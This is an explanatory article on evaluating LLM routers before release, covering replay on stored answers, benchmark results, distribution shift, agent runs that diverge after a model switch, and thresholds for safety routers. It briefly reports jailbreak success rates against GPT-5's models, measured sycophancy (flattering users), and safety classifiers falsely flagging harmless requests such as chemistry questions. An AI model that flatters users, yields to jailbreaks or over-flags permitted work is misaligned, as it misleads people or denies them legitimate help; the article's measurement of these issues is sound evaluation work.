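# Testing Model Routers Before Release: Offline Evaluation and Live A/B Tests

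## What a model router decides and what a test must find out

A model router decides which AI model, or which version of a model, answers a request. Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants often keep several large language models in service. A model that works through a problem at length costs more and takes longer to reply than a small, quick one, and on many everyday requests the extra work does not improve the answer. Some products let the user choose a model from a menu. Others choose automatically using a routing policy, a rule that gives the model to use for each request, or the probability of choosing each model.

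Before a company replaces one routing policy with another, it needs to know how the change will affect the answers, costs and risks of the whole service. It can test the new policy on recorded or invented requests, without applying the router's choices to live users. It can also run the policy on live traffic, the requests that real users and programs send to the deployed system. The two approaches yield different kinds of evidence, largely because only one model normally answers each live request.

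### One request through the GPT-5 router

OpenAI made a router a central part of ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5 combined a fast model for most questions (gpt-5-main) with a reasoning model for harder ones (gpt-5-thinking), which writes out a long internal chain of thought before replying. The router chose between them in real time based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools, and any explicit instruction from the user, such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, a mini version of each model took over.

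Suppose a user pastes in a rental contract and asks whether the landlord may keep the deposit. The router can use the question, the contract, the conversation so far, and perhaps an instruction to take time over the answer. The system card does not describe how the router weighs these inputs. *OrcaRouter* (2026), a research design for a router in commercial service, illustrates how routing can work. The software turns the request into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and the policy picks one of the models then active to write the answer. The system then records a reward, a single number that combines the quality of the response, the cost of generating it and penalties for operational problems.

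OpenAI lists three signals it used to continuously train the GPT-5 router: whether users switched models, how often they preferred one response to another, and measured correctness. Continuous training complicates any test because the router in service a month later may differ slightly from the one that passed.

The router's choice matters more when the models differ more, and GPT-5's two models differed widely on some requests. On the hard portion of HealthBench, a test of answers in health conversations, gpt-5-thinking scored 46.2% and gpt-5-main 25.5%. A router that split these questions evenly between the two, regardless of difficulty, would score about 36% overall. The models also differed in safety. When testers wrapped requests about violence in known jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's refusals), gpt-5-main gave an unsafe response 5.2% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 0.1%.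 A router meant to save time and money therefore also affects how likely a jailbreak is to succeed. The GPT-5 system card evaluates individual models and their safeguards, but not the router's choices.

OpenAI has since returned much of the choice to users. By the time of GPT-5.4, automatic switching had become an option in a settings menu, as The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* reported. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* told paying users to set the amount of thinking themselves with a slider. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* notes that ChatGPT can still add reasoning on its own when the user has selected the quick setting.

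### Routing for cost, for safety and for server capacity

The GPT-5 router traded quality against cost and speed, and most research on routing concerns routers of this sort. Some compare a new request with earlier ones whose results are on file and pick the model that did well on the nearest matches. Others learn to predict each model's quality and cost from the request itself. Either way the router needs an exchange rate between the two. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, write the usefulness of a choice as quality minus weighted cost:

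$$u = q - \lambda c$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the answer, $c$ is its cost, and $\lambda$ is the weight that the user or operator puts on cost. Suppose the fast model has a 70% chance of answering the deposit question correctly and costs one cent, while the reasoning model has an 85% chance and costs six cents. If a dollar is worth two correct answers ($\lambda = 2$), the fast model scores 0.68 and the reasoning model 0.73, so the request should go to the reasoning model. At $\lambda = 4$ the scores are 0.66 and 0.61, so it should go to the fast model. The two models tie at $\lambda = 3$. Only $\lambda$ differs between these cases, so any judgment that a router "chose wrongly" assumes a value of $\lambda$, even if nobody states it.

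A safety router sends a request to another model based on its judged risk, regardless of cost or difficulty. Anthropic runs one on Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, automated checks look for requests in areas such as offensive cybersecurity and biology, and a less capable Opus model may answer a flagged request instead, which is called a fallback. Some older models in ChatGPT may also still route requests automatically for safety, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. A filter, such as the two-stage biology monitor that OpenAI placed around gpt-5-thinking, differs from a router because it blocks an answer without sending the request to another model.

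The serving layer sits beneath both and sends each request to a particular pool of servers running the chosen model. In principle, the choice of pool affects only how long the response takes. But if the pools have different settings, a request sent to the wrong one can get a worse answer even when the routing policy chose the right model.

Real products combine these decisions. The automatic mode in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, selects a model based on the complexity of the request and which models are available at that moment, according to GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026). Because availability depends on the state of the servers, the router may choose a different mix of models in a test run at a quiet hour than it does for users at the busiest time of day.

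### The answer nobody sees

Suppose the router sends the deposit question to the fast model, and the answer is wrong. That was a routing mistake only if the reasoning model would have answered correctly, but the reasoning model never received the question. Ordinary logs do not contain this counterfactual outcome, meaning the result if the request had gone to the model that was not chosen. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) treats routing as a contextual bandit problem, a standard framework for this situation. In each round, a learner observes a context, picks one action, and receives feedback only for that action.

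Comparing the models' average results in the logs does not close the gap, because the models may have received requests of different difficulty. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a router that sends harder requests to the larger model, which lowers that model's average. To see how large the error can be, suppose a router receives 500 easy and 500 hard requests, and sends 90% of the easy ones to the fast model and 90% of the hard ones to the reasoning model.

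| | Correct on easy requests | Correct on hard requests | Average in the logs | Average if it answered all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model | 90% | 30% | 84% | 60% |
| Reasoning model | 96% | 60% | 64% | 78% |

The reasoning model is better on both easy and hard requests, yet its average score in the logs is 20 points lower than the fast model's. An operator who trusted these averages would shift traffic to the fast model and make the service worse. Logging more requests routed in the same way would not help, because it would only make the misleading averages more precise.

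The direct remedy is to run every query on every model. *LLMRouter* (2026), a software framework for building and comparing routers, does this to produce training data for routers, and stores the performance and cost of each query-model pair in a table. The table includes every counterfactual outcome, but only for the metrics it records. When the framework evaluates a router, however, it sends each test query only to the model the router selects. Tsiourvas and colleagues object that exhaustive querying is prohibitively expensive and that new models arrive too fast to keep the tables current.

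Even if computing were free, a company could not observe how users would have reacted to an answer they never saw. It could generate a second answer to every live request without showing it to the user, and a grader could mark both, but this would not reveal whether the unseen answer would have prompted a follow-up question, a complaint or a return visit the next day. Users who ask another model to answer the same request provide a partial comparison, but they are likely to be the ones who disliked the first answer, so they are a poor sample of everybody else.

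### The value of a policy

The quantity that a test of a router tries to estimate is the policy's value, the average outcome over live requests under the policy's choices:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid x)\, Y_x(a)\right]$$

In this formula, $x$ is a request from live traffic, $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ sends that request to model $a$, and $Y_x(a)$ is the outcome if model $a$ answers. If a router always sends a given request to the same model, the sum reduces to that model's outcome. The outcome can be correctness, the user's rating, cost, delay, or a combination such as $q - \lambda c$. A release decision depends on the difference between the new policy's value and the old one's.

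Research papers estimate something close to this, but over a dataset instead of live traffic. *LLMRank* (2025), for instance, defines a router's expected quality and cost as averages over a dataset of prompts with known answers. These averages carry over if the prompts resemble live traffic. A difference between the requests in the test data and those in live traffic is called distribution shift. For example, a benchmark of exam questions may contain no half-finished emails, no forty-message conversations and no prompts that begin with "think hard" because the user has learned that the phrase gets the better model. A router can itself lead users to add such phrases, so a sample that matched live traffic before release may no longer match it afterwards.

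*The Routing Plateau* (2026) builds this dependence into its definition of a routing problem, which is a distribution of queries paired with a fixed pool of models. The best accuracy that any router could reach depends only on that pair. An unchanged router's score can fall because the requests have become harder or because a strong model has left the pool, so scores from different months are comparable only when the queries and the pool have stayed much the same.

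An average can also hide failures on rare requests, so no single value of $V$ is enough to decide whether to release a router. If one request in 10,000 is for help with a weapon, a router that mishandles every such request and gets everything else right still scores 99.99%.

### The claims behind a release, and the tests

A decision to release a router depends on several claims, any of which can be false while the others are true:

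- The software works: requests reach the model that the policy chose, with the conversation intact. Within days of the GPT-5 launch, as Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported, OpenAI said it had fixed buggy routing.
- The answers are good enough, both on average and for the kinds of request that the new policy moves to a different model.
- Costs and delays hold at full load, when queues form and some models may be unavailable.
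- Users fare better over time. A person may like a quick answer today and discover next week that it was wrong.
- A safety router catches risky requests, including those from people who disguise them.
- It leaves harmless requests alone. A router that flagged everything would catch every risky request and be useless.

Published router benchmarks cover only part of this list. *RouterArena* (2025) scores routers on accuracy, cost, how often they find the cheapest model that answers correctly, how stable their choices are when the input changes slightly, and added delay. None of these measures how users fare over weeks or whether a dangerous request got through. *RouteJudge* (2026) makes the related criticism that the usual offline scores measure whether a router picked the model that does best on the benchmark, which may not be the one real users would prefer after considering cost and waiting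 time.

The GPT-5 system card reports both offline and live tests of one property, though for a model and not for the router. The property was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, OpenAI gave GPT-4o, the older model, a score of 0.145 and gpt-5-main 0.052, a drop of 64% (lower is better). In early tests on live traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The agreement is encouraging, but the offline test scores responses to chosen messages, while the live test measures how often sycophancy occurs in real conversations, so the two results may not move together next time.

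The first offline method is replay, which scores a routing policy by looking up stored outputs from the models it would have chosen. Testers run a safety router on conversations that people have already labelled risky or harmless and count its errors in each group. Off-policy evaluation uses the old router's logs to estimate how the new one would have performed, correcting for how unevenly the old router distributed requests. A shadow test runs the new router on copies of live requests while users still see the old router's results.

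In a canary release, the new router serves live users for the first time, handling a small share of traffic while engineers watch for faults. An A/B test randomly assigns users or conversations to the old or new router, so the difference between the groups' average outcomes estimates the difference in value between the two routing policies.

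## Scoring routers on answers recorded in advance

Once every candidate model has answered every test question, replay can score any number of routers from the stored marks and costs. No candidate model has to run again, so testing another router takes little more time than the router takes to choose models.

The method is sound for single questions, such as the tenant's question about the deposit, because the question is the same whichever model receives it and a model's answer does not depend on whether a router or a test script sent the request. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) accepts replay for single questions for these reasons but rejects it for tasks that take many steps.

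### The lookup table and the cost-quality curve

Replay estimates a router's value by averaging stored results over the test questions instead of live traffic. Two routers that pick the same model for a question get the same result on it, so only the questions on which they disagree affect the comparison. If they agree on 950 of 1,000 questions, their scores can differ by at most five points.

*RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) provides an early table of this kind, with 405,467 stored results from 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude v2. The paper plots each model as a point, with average cost on the horizontal axis and average quality on the vertical axis. A router with an adjustable weight on cost produces one point for each setting, and these points form a curve.

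A router's curve means little without baselines. One baseline is the best single model, used for every question, and another is a random choice among the models. Hu and colleagues add a stricter version of the random choice, the Zero router, which mixes the models in the best fixed proportions for a given budget without reading the question. Suppose the fast model scores 60% at one cent a question and the reasoning model scores 80% at six cents. A router that scores 70% at four cents does worse than the Zero router, which would send a random 60% of the questions to the reasoning model and the rest to the fast one, and score 72% for the same average cost.

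To compare whole curves, Hu and colleagues average the quality over a shared range of costs:

$$\text{AIQ} = \frac{1}{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}\int_{c_{\min}}^{c_{\max}} \tilde{R}(c)\,dc$$

Here $\tilde{R}(c)$ is the best quality that a router can reach at cost $c$ using one of its settings or a random mixture of them. A router can have a high average and still perform poorly at the operator's budget, so the curve is more useful for choosing a router.

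Most benchmarks also report the score of what is usually called the oracle, which picks the cheapest model whose stored answer is correct. No router can beat the oracle on the same table, but the gap between them exaggerates how much the router could improve. If 11 models guess independently on a question with four options, at least one will be right about 96% of the time, so the oracle would score about 96% while a real router would score 25%. With only one stored answer per model, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from poor routing and how much from lucky guesses.

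### What the benchmarks found

Hu and colleagues trained two simple kinds of router on 70% of their questions and tested them on the rest. One kind looked up the most similar training questions, and the other used a small neural network. Both matched the best single models at a similar or lower cost, but neither clearly beat the weighted coin overall. They did better than the coin on MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, but worse on ARC-Challenge, a reasoning test, and MBPP, a coding test.

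The routers did much better on 800 real queries from a search company's users, where some of the candidate models could search the web, and all of them clearly beat the coin. They learned to send queries with signs of a recent topic, such as "2024", to the models with search. The difference between the models was large here, and the wording of a query often showed which kind of model it needed.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *LLMRouterBench* with newer models and more routers. To compare cost and quality, they collected answers from 13 models to 12,446 prompts in ten datasets. The costs below are relative to GPT-5's and are calculated from the benchmark's totals.

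| | Average accuracy | Cost (GPT-5 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53.5% | 42 |
| GPT-5, the best single model | 66.0% | 100 |
| Avengers-Pro, cheaper setting | 66.2% | 70 |
| Avengers-Pro, most accurate setting | 68.6% | 98 |
| Best single model for each dataset | 69.2% | 101 |
| Oracle | 85.7% | 18 |

Avengers-Pro, the best router in the test, sorts questions into 64 clusters by similarity and assigns models to each cluster. Some of its developers also worked on the benchmark. It matched GPT-5's accuracy at about 30% lower cost, or scored 2.6 points higher at about the same cost. Several other published routers scored below GPT-5 alone, as did the automatic router of OpenRouter, a commercial service that sells access to many models. On the nine datasets it could run, OpenRouter's router scored 49.7% and GPT-5 scored 65.6%, even though GPT-5 was among the models the router could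 choose.

A rule that recognised each dataset and sent all of its questions to one model would have scored 69.2%, slightly more than the best router. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test with 20 small models, where the rule scored 73.1% and the best router 71.9%. They infer that much of the gain from routing may come from telling mathematics from code, and less from judging individual questions. The training and test questions came from the same datasets, so a router could do better by recognising a dataset's subject and style. Live requests offer fewer such cues, because a single message may contain a contract, a calculation and a request to draft an email.

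*RouterArena* instead tests each router with the models it normally uses. It sends about 8,400 questions to 12 routers, records which model each router picks, and reuses stored answers where it can. Microsoft's Azure router scored 68.1% at $0.54 per 1,000 questions. Not Diamond, another commercial router, scored 68.0% but cost $9.34, while MIRT-BERT, an academic design, scored 66.9% for $0.15.

These figures are useful to someone buying a complete service, but less useful for judging the routing itself. A router with strong models can score well even if it chooses badly, an objection that Li and colleagues also raise. GPT-5 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, 74.0% at $14.02 per 1,000 questions. But *RouterArena* lists the same 74.0% for GPT-5 as a single model, so the entry adds no evidence about how well a router chose. GPT-5's overall rank also changes with the weight given to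 cost, from first of the 12 when accuracy counts a hundred times as much as cost, to fifth at ten times and last when the two count equally.

### When live traffic has a different mix

Suppose a company tests a new router on a set that contains 90% short questions and 10% bulk queries, which programs send in large batches, for instance to pull the dates out of thousands of invoices. Under the router's choices, the models succeed on 95% of the short questions and 70% of the bulk queries. The replay score is

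$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 70\% = 92.5\%$$

In live traffic, bulk queries make up 40% of requests, so the router achieves

$$0.6 \times 95\% + 0.4 \times 70\% = 85\%$$

The router and the models behave exactly as they did in the test. The whole loss of 7.5 points comes from the mix.

The company can repair this error without running a model again. It measures the share $w_g$ of each kind of request $g$ in live traffic and averages the stored results with those shares:

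$$\hat{V}_{\text{live}} = \sum_g w_g\,\bar{Y}_g$$

where $\bar{Y}_g$ is the router's average result on test questions of kind $g$. With shares of 60% and 40% the formula gives 85%, the correct answer.

Reweighting works only if the test questions of each kind resemble the live requests of that kind. If the live batches contain scanned invoices but the test batches contain clean text, success on live bulk queries might be only 50%. The true average would then be 77%, but reweighting would still give 85%. Reweighting also can't help with a kind of request that the test set lacks, because there is no stored result to weight.

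Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise when it relies heavily on a small group. In a test of 1,000 questions, only 100 would be bulk queries. The 95% margin of error on the original score is about 1.6 points either way. After reweighting, those 100 queries make up 40% of the estimate, and the margin grows to about 3.7 points. A company that knows its live mix in advance is better off collecting more bulk queries.

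A change in the mix of questions can reverse a ranking as well as lower a score. *RouterArena* reports accuracy separately for easy, medium and hard questions. Azure's router scores 93.3%, 59.5% and 17.9%, and MIRT-BERT scores 95.9%, 56.8% and 7.1%. Azure's router leads by 1.2 points on the whole set, but MIRT-BERT would lead by 81.7% to 81.1% in a service where 70% of requests were easy, 25% medium and 5% hard. These margins are small, as are many of those between neighbours on a leaderboard.

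However, an operator could not easily make that correction. *RouterArena* calls a question hard if at most four of 42 models answer it correctly, and easy if at least 20 do. An operator does not know how many of those models would correctly answer a new request. Reweighting requires grouping requests by something the operator can identify in live traffic, such as their length, their language, or whether a person or a program sent them.

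Every benchmark average depends on the benchmark's mix of questions, even if its designers did not intend that mix to represent live traffic. MMLU supplies 57 of the 64 tasks in RouterBench, according to *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026). *RouterArena* sets the ratio of science to humanities questions at two to one. Li and colleagues give each of their ten datasets the same weight, although one has 60 competition mathematics problems and another has 4,326 short factual questions. One mathematics problem therefore counts as much as 72 factual questions. An operator whose users rarely ask for competition mathematics should use the results for each dataset instead of the average.

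Reweighting the scores also doesn't change how a router was trained. A router learns from examples which model suits which question, and it may choose badly when the subject is new. *LLM Router* (2026) tests this by training six routers on science and engineering questions and scoring them on 3,503 questions from the humanities and social sciences. They scored 0.4 to 5.7 points lower than versions trained on a broader set, and GraphRouter fell from first place to fourth. The paper's own design, one of the six, lost 0.7 points. The broader set also contained different and possibly more examples, so the change of subject may not explain the whole loss.

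The losses can be larger when the task also changes. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, GraphRouter scored 5.5 points below the largest model on familiar tasks and 12 points below it on three unfamiliar ones. The paper's own router scored higher than the largest model in both cases. A company can run the same check before release by leaving one kind of request out of the training data and scoring the router on it.

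There is less evidence on how much natural changes in traffic matter. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) finds that shifts between training prompts and users' prompts correlate with worse performance after deployment. This is a reason to check a router's test set against recent traffic, but the correlation is for individual models and doesn't provide an estimate of how much a router's performance would drop.

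### Replaced models, faulty marks and invented prompts

The stored answers come from particular versions of the models. When a provider replaces a version, the table describes a model that no longer receives requests. The replacement may do worse, so the old results are not a safe lower estimate of its performance. *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs* (2025) lists average scores on RouterBench of 0.648 for Claude v1 and 0.512 for the later Claude v2, which also cost slightly more. A router that had learned to favour Claude v1 would have lost accuracy by switching to its successor.

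Updating a table is affordable at the scale of a benchmark, since adding a new model means running only that model on the stored questions. Li and colleagues spent about $2,772 on the 13 models, including about $500 for marking. Answers to all the prompts cost $416 from GPT-5 and $16 from DeepSeek-V3. Tsiourvas and colleagues object that querying every model on every prompt costs too much. That objection is stronger for a company that wants to cover millions of its own requests, or for long tasks that each take many model calls.

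Stored delays go out of date faster than stored answers, because the time a user waits depends on how busy the servers are, and a new router changes how much work each server gets. In Li and colleagues' data, two models with similar accuracy and cost on one test took about 262 and 32 seconds. A router optimized for speed would send everything to the faster model, and the resulting queue would push the wait above 32 seconds. *Lodestar* (2026), a design for a router that learns while in service, starts from this problem. The conditions its predictor has to learn depend partly on the routing policy in effect. Replay can therefore compare prices and answers, but it cannot show delays under the load a new policy would create.

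The marks in the table can also be wrong. A program can check answers to multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems, but a second language model often marks answers to open questions. In the cost-quality part of LLMRouterBench, language models mark the answers for three of the ten datasets, and those three contain 58% of the prompts. One of the judges, DeepSeek-V3, is also a candidate, so it marks its own answers.

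A judge that errs equally often on right and wrong answers, and at the same rate for every model, shrinks the measured differences between routers but doesn't change their order. With an error rate of 10%, a true gap of five points appears as four. Errors that favour one model can change the order. Suppose the fast model is right on 70% of questions and the reasoning model on 74%, and the judge accepts a fifth of the fast model's wrong answers because they sound confident, but makes no other errors. The fast model's score rises to 76%, so a router trained on these marks will learn to choose the worse model, and a test that uses them will reward that choice. Repeating the marking with another judge is an easy precaution. *False Floors* (2026), a study of safety routing, found that the size of one effect depended on the judge when the pool of models was large.

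A cascade is a router that asks the cheapest model first, has a judge examine the answer, and moves to a more expensive model if the answer is not good enough. Hu and colleagues simulated cascades on their stored answers, using a judge that returned the true mark but reversed it at a chosen rate. The cascades clearly beat the single models and the weighted coin when the judge's error rate was at most 10%, but their performance could fall quickly above 20%. A replay score for a cascade therefore holds only for a judge as accurate as the simulated one.

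Testers can also invent prompts to see whether a particular change affects the router's choice. They might submit the deposit question with and without "think hard", or attach a two-page contract and then a 40-page one. Invented prompts don't reflect how often users write such requests, so testers should leave them out of the estimate of average performance unless the operator can weight them by their share of live traffic.

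*RouterArena* uses invented prompts to measure stability. GPT-4o rewrote 420 of its questions by paraphrasing them, changing the grammar, substituting synonyms or adding typing errors, and the testers counted how often a router still chose the same model. Most routers changed their choice often. However, the testers told GPT-4o to make "extremely strong and highly disruptive" changes, which go well beyond an ordinary user's mistakes. A changed choice also does no harm if both models answer correctly. A router that always picked the same model would get a perfect stability score, and RouteLLM, which switches between only two models, ranks first for stability but has an overall accuracy of 47.0%. A better test would check whether the answer to each rewritten question got worse, which would require storing answers to those questions too.

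### When the choice changes the next step

The condition that makes replay valid does not hold for coding agents. At each step, the model issues a command and reads the output before issuing the next one. If a router switches models at step 10, the new model may open a different file from the old one, and the rest of the log then doesn't show what would have happened after the switch.

Gonuguntla measured how quickly this happens on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software that an agent has to fix, allowing at most 50 steps for each. The study compared a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a larger one, Qwen3-14B. Both were quantised, meaning their numbers had reduced precision, to fit on modest hardware.

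Each experiment began with one model working on a task until it finished or ran out of steps. Gonuguntla then went back to two points, 30% and 70% of the way through the run. At each point, the test software started a fresh copy of the environment, repeated the recorded commands up to that point, and restored the model's message history. One branch then continued with the other model, and a control branch continued with the original model, because even an unchanged model may take a different path the second time. The rebuilding was accurate, with every repeated command returning the same status code as before in 707 of 708 branches. The experiments included about 900 runs, in six rounds of 30 tasks, half of which switched from the small model to the large one and half the other way.

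The table shows what share of the original run's remaining steps each branch repeated exactly before it first differed. A replayed log would still describe the right situation only for these steps.

| | Same model, early | Switched, early | Same model, late | Switched, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model to large | 27.3% | 3.2% | 62.7% | 34.4% |
| Large model to small | 73.8% | 8.0% | 85.8% | 39.4% |

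After an early switch, about three quarters of the branches differed at the first command. The controls did so 35% of the time for the small model and 6% for the large one. The measure is strict, since it counts a harmless variation in a command as a difference and ignores everything after it. But the controls were measured the same way, and they matched the original run for much longer. For both switch directions and both switch points, commands in the switched branches differed more from the original run than those in the controls, and the 95% confidence intervals for the difference excluded zero.

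Switching models also changed whether the agent fixed the fault in five branches, while none of the 359 controls had such an outcome flip. The five flips came from three tasks. The small model had failed two of them alone; the agent solved one after an early switch to the large model, and the other after a switch at either point. The large model had solved the third task alone, but the agent failed it after a switch to the small model at either point. The flips are weaker evidence than the changes in commands because, counting each task once, all three would fall on the switched side by chance about one time in eight.

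Gonuguntla then tested replay's prediction that a run switched to either the large or the small model would end the way that model's own full run on the task had ended. Across the four kinds of switch, the predictions matched the real outcomes in 97% to 100% of cases. These figures mean little, because the models solved only 0% to 3% of the tasks in their original runs, so almost any forecast of failure was correct. Over all 356 switches, replay was right 351 times, while always predicting failure would have been right 353 times.

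The informative cases are the five in which the agent succeeded after a switch or replay predicted that it would. Replay was wrong on all five, predicting failure for the three rescues and success in two cases where the agent failed. The three rescues are also among the five outcome flips. The other two flips are lost solutions, for which replay correctly predicted failure. The code changes that replay predicted also had almost nothing in common with those the agents produced, with average similarities between 0.00 and 0.11 on a scale where identical text scores 1.

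The study shows that most of the logged steps after an early switch describe situations the new model never reaches, so a good replay score for a router that switches partway needs support from real runs. It does not show that replay would rank one router above a better one. It tested fixed switches at two points, not routers that decide when to switch, and it used one agent program, one set of tasks and two related models. Stronger models that solve most tasks might reach the same result by different routes, so their logs could predict success better even though the individual steps differed. They might equally produce more outcome flips, since there would be more tasks that only one of the two models could solve.

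The controls also showed that a stored log did not always match what the same model would do when run again. Gonuguntla ran the models at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely next word each time and should give the same answer to the same input. Yet the small model departed from its original run in 90% to 96% of its control branches, and the large one in about half. Gonuguntla attributes the difference between the models to the way the software served them, since they used different number formats. But the models also differed in size, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

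Chance variation in a model's answers affects the label on an individual question more than it affects average scores, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out over thousands of answers. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, the table still records only a success or a failure, and a router trained on that record learns from a result decided by chance. Li and colleagues store one answer per model and question and average over five train-test splits, which does not show how much the scores would change if the models answered again. Running a sample of the questions several times would estimate that variation.

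Replay can still work for agents if the router chooses a model at the start and keeps it until the task is finished, because the stored result of a whole run is then one that the choice could have produced. For a router that switches models partway through, Gonuguntla recommends live or branched runs. Statistical corrections such as importance weighting could in principle make existing logs usable, but over 50 steps, very few logged runs would influence the estimate.

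## Testing safety routers on labelled conversations

A safety router has to move the right conversations, but the stored marks used in replay do not show whether it does. To test this, clinicians, security specialists or other experts label each conversation in a set as risky or harmless. The router's classifier then scores each conversation for risk. The operator sets a threshold, and any conversation that scores above it counts as a fallback.

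Suppose one user writes "I don't see the point of going on" and another writes "this deadline is killing me". A router can flag both, neither or only one of them, and it makes an error if it misses the first or flags the second. Three rates summarise the results over many conversations:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of risky conversations that the router flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags.
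- Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are risky.

### Why most flags can be false

Sensitivity and the false positive rate each describe one group of conversations, so they stay the same when the proportion of risky conversations changes. Precision also depends on the base rate $\pi$, the share of live requests that are risky:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

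Here $s$ is the sensitivity and $f$ is the false positive rate. A router with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate has 99% precision on a test set with equal numbers of risky and harmless requests. If only 0.1% of live requests are risky, a million requests include 1,000 risky ones, and the router flags 950 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 8.7%.

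| Base rate | True flags per million requests | False flags per million requests | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% |
| 8% | 76,000 | 9,200 | 89.2% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The same router can therefore look excellent or poor depending on the base rate chosen. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports precision at a base rate of 8%, an estimate of the share of malicious requests in live use. Signs of a mental health emergency are far rarer than that on ChatGPT.

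Test sets seldom come close to such rates. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of software that detects agents under an attacker's control. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One of their own detectors gave a random attack a higher score than a random harmless session 87.9% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks, so testers need realistic harmless conversations as well as a realistic base rate.

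Low precision matters less for a router than for a filter that blocks requests. In the example with a base rate of 0.1%, the router moves about 1.1% of traffic. A harmless user whose request is moved loses little if the other model answers equally well, but loses more if that model is slower or less capable. Because nearly all live requests are harmless, the share that a router flags is close to its false positive rate, so a shadow test can estimate that rate by counting the requests the router would have moved.

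### Setting the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more risky conversations but also flags more harmless ones. If a correct fallback does $B$ units of good and a false one does $C$ units of harm, a fallback is worthwhile when the probability that the conversation is risky exceeds $C/(B+C)$. If an operator judges the good to be 99 times the harm, this cutoff is 1%.

A classifier's score is rarely the probability that a conversation is risky, even if the score was accurate on the test set. On a balanced set, a score of 90% means that nine such conversations are risky for every one that is harmless. If the base rate is 0.1%, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. The operator in the example should therefore leave the conversation with its current model.

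Testers can also fix one error rate and measure the other. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) did this with a safety classifier that could reason before labelling a text. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it. A tester who compared the two versions on accuracy would have chosen the worse one for a service that had to keep false positives to 1%.

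An operator can instead limit misses. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), a threshold designed to do this kept the miss rate between 8.4% and 11.5%, near its target, for every variant tested. The number of safe cases it let through depended on how well the classifier ranked cases by risk. Another threshold in the study, set at each batch's average score, labelled about half of every batch unsafe, whatever the batch contained. It could therefore pass a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases and then flag about half of live traffic.

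A fixed threshold can fail in the same way when the conversations change. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) applied a threshold set on one collection of conversations to 120 ordinary chats, and the detector flagged all of them. Another detector, with thresholds set on two versions of a different test set, flagged 11.6% and 20.0% of about 1,000 ordinary chats. A variant of it designed to ignore superficial features of the wording flagged none. The testers had removed chats with known unsafe keywords, so real traffic might produce more false flags.

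The threshold can also depend on how many people are available to review flags. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where most of the team works. They ran a language model as a judge four times on each of 10,000 sessions from September 2025. Clinicians reviewed the 276 sessions that the judge had flagged at least once and Ash's own classifier had not, and found signs of suicide risk or self-harm in 45. Reviewing that many sessions was more work than the clinicians could sustain, so the team required three flags out of four for another 10,000 sessions from December. The clinicians then reviewed 68 sessions and confirmed signs of risk in 35.

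### False flags over a session

A false positive rate per message understates how many people a router affects, because a long session gives it many chances to err. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in $n$ harmless messages is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a router has a false positive rate of 0.5% per message and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in 20 messages is 9.5%. This matters for ChatGPT because its safety router works message by message, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025).

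Errors within a session usually aren't independent, because the messages tend to share a subject and a way of writing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of filters against jailbreaks, found a false positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a harder science test. A graduate student who spends an afternoon on advanced chemistry could trigger such a filter repeatedly, while someone planning a holiday might never trigger it.

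Suppose 100 sessions of 20 messages contain ten false flags, again 0.5% of messages. If the errors were independent, they would affect between nine and ten sessions on average. If they instead fell in two chemists' sessions, five in each, they would affect 2% of sessions, but each chemist would lose the chosen model five times. A tester can measure this clustering by running whole harmless sessions through the router and counting the affected sessions and the flags in each.

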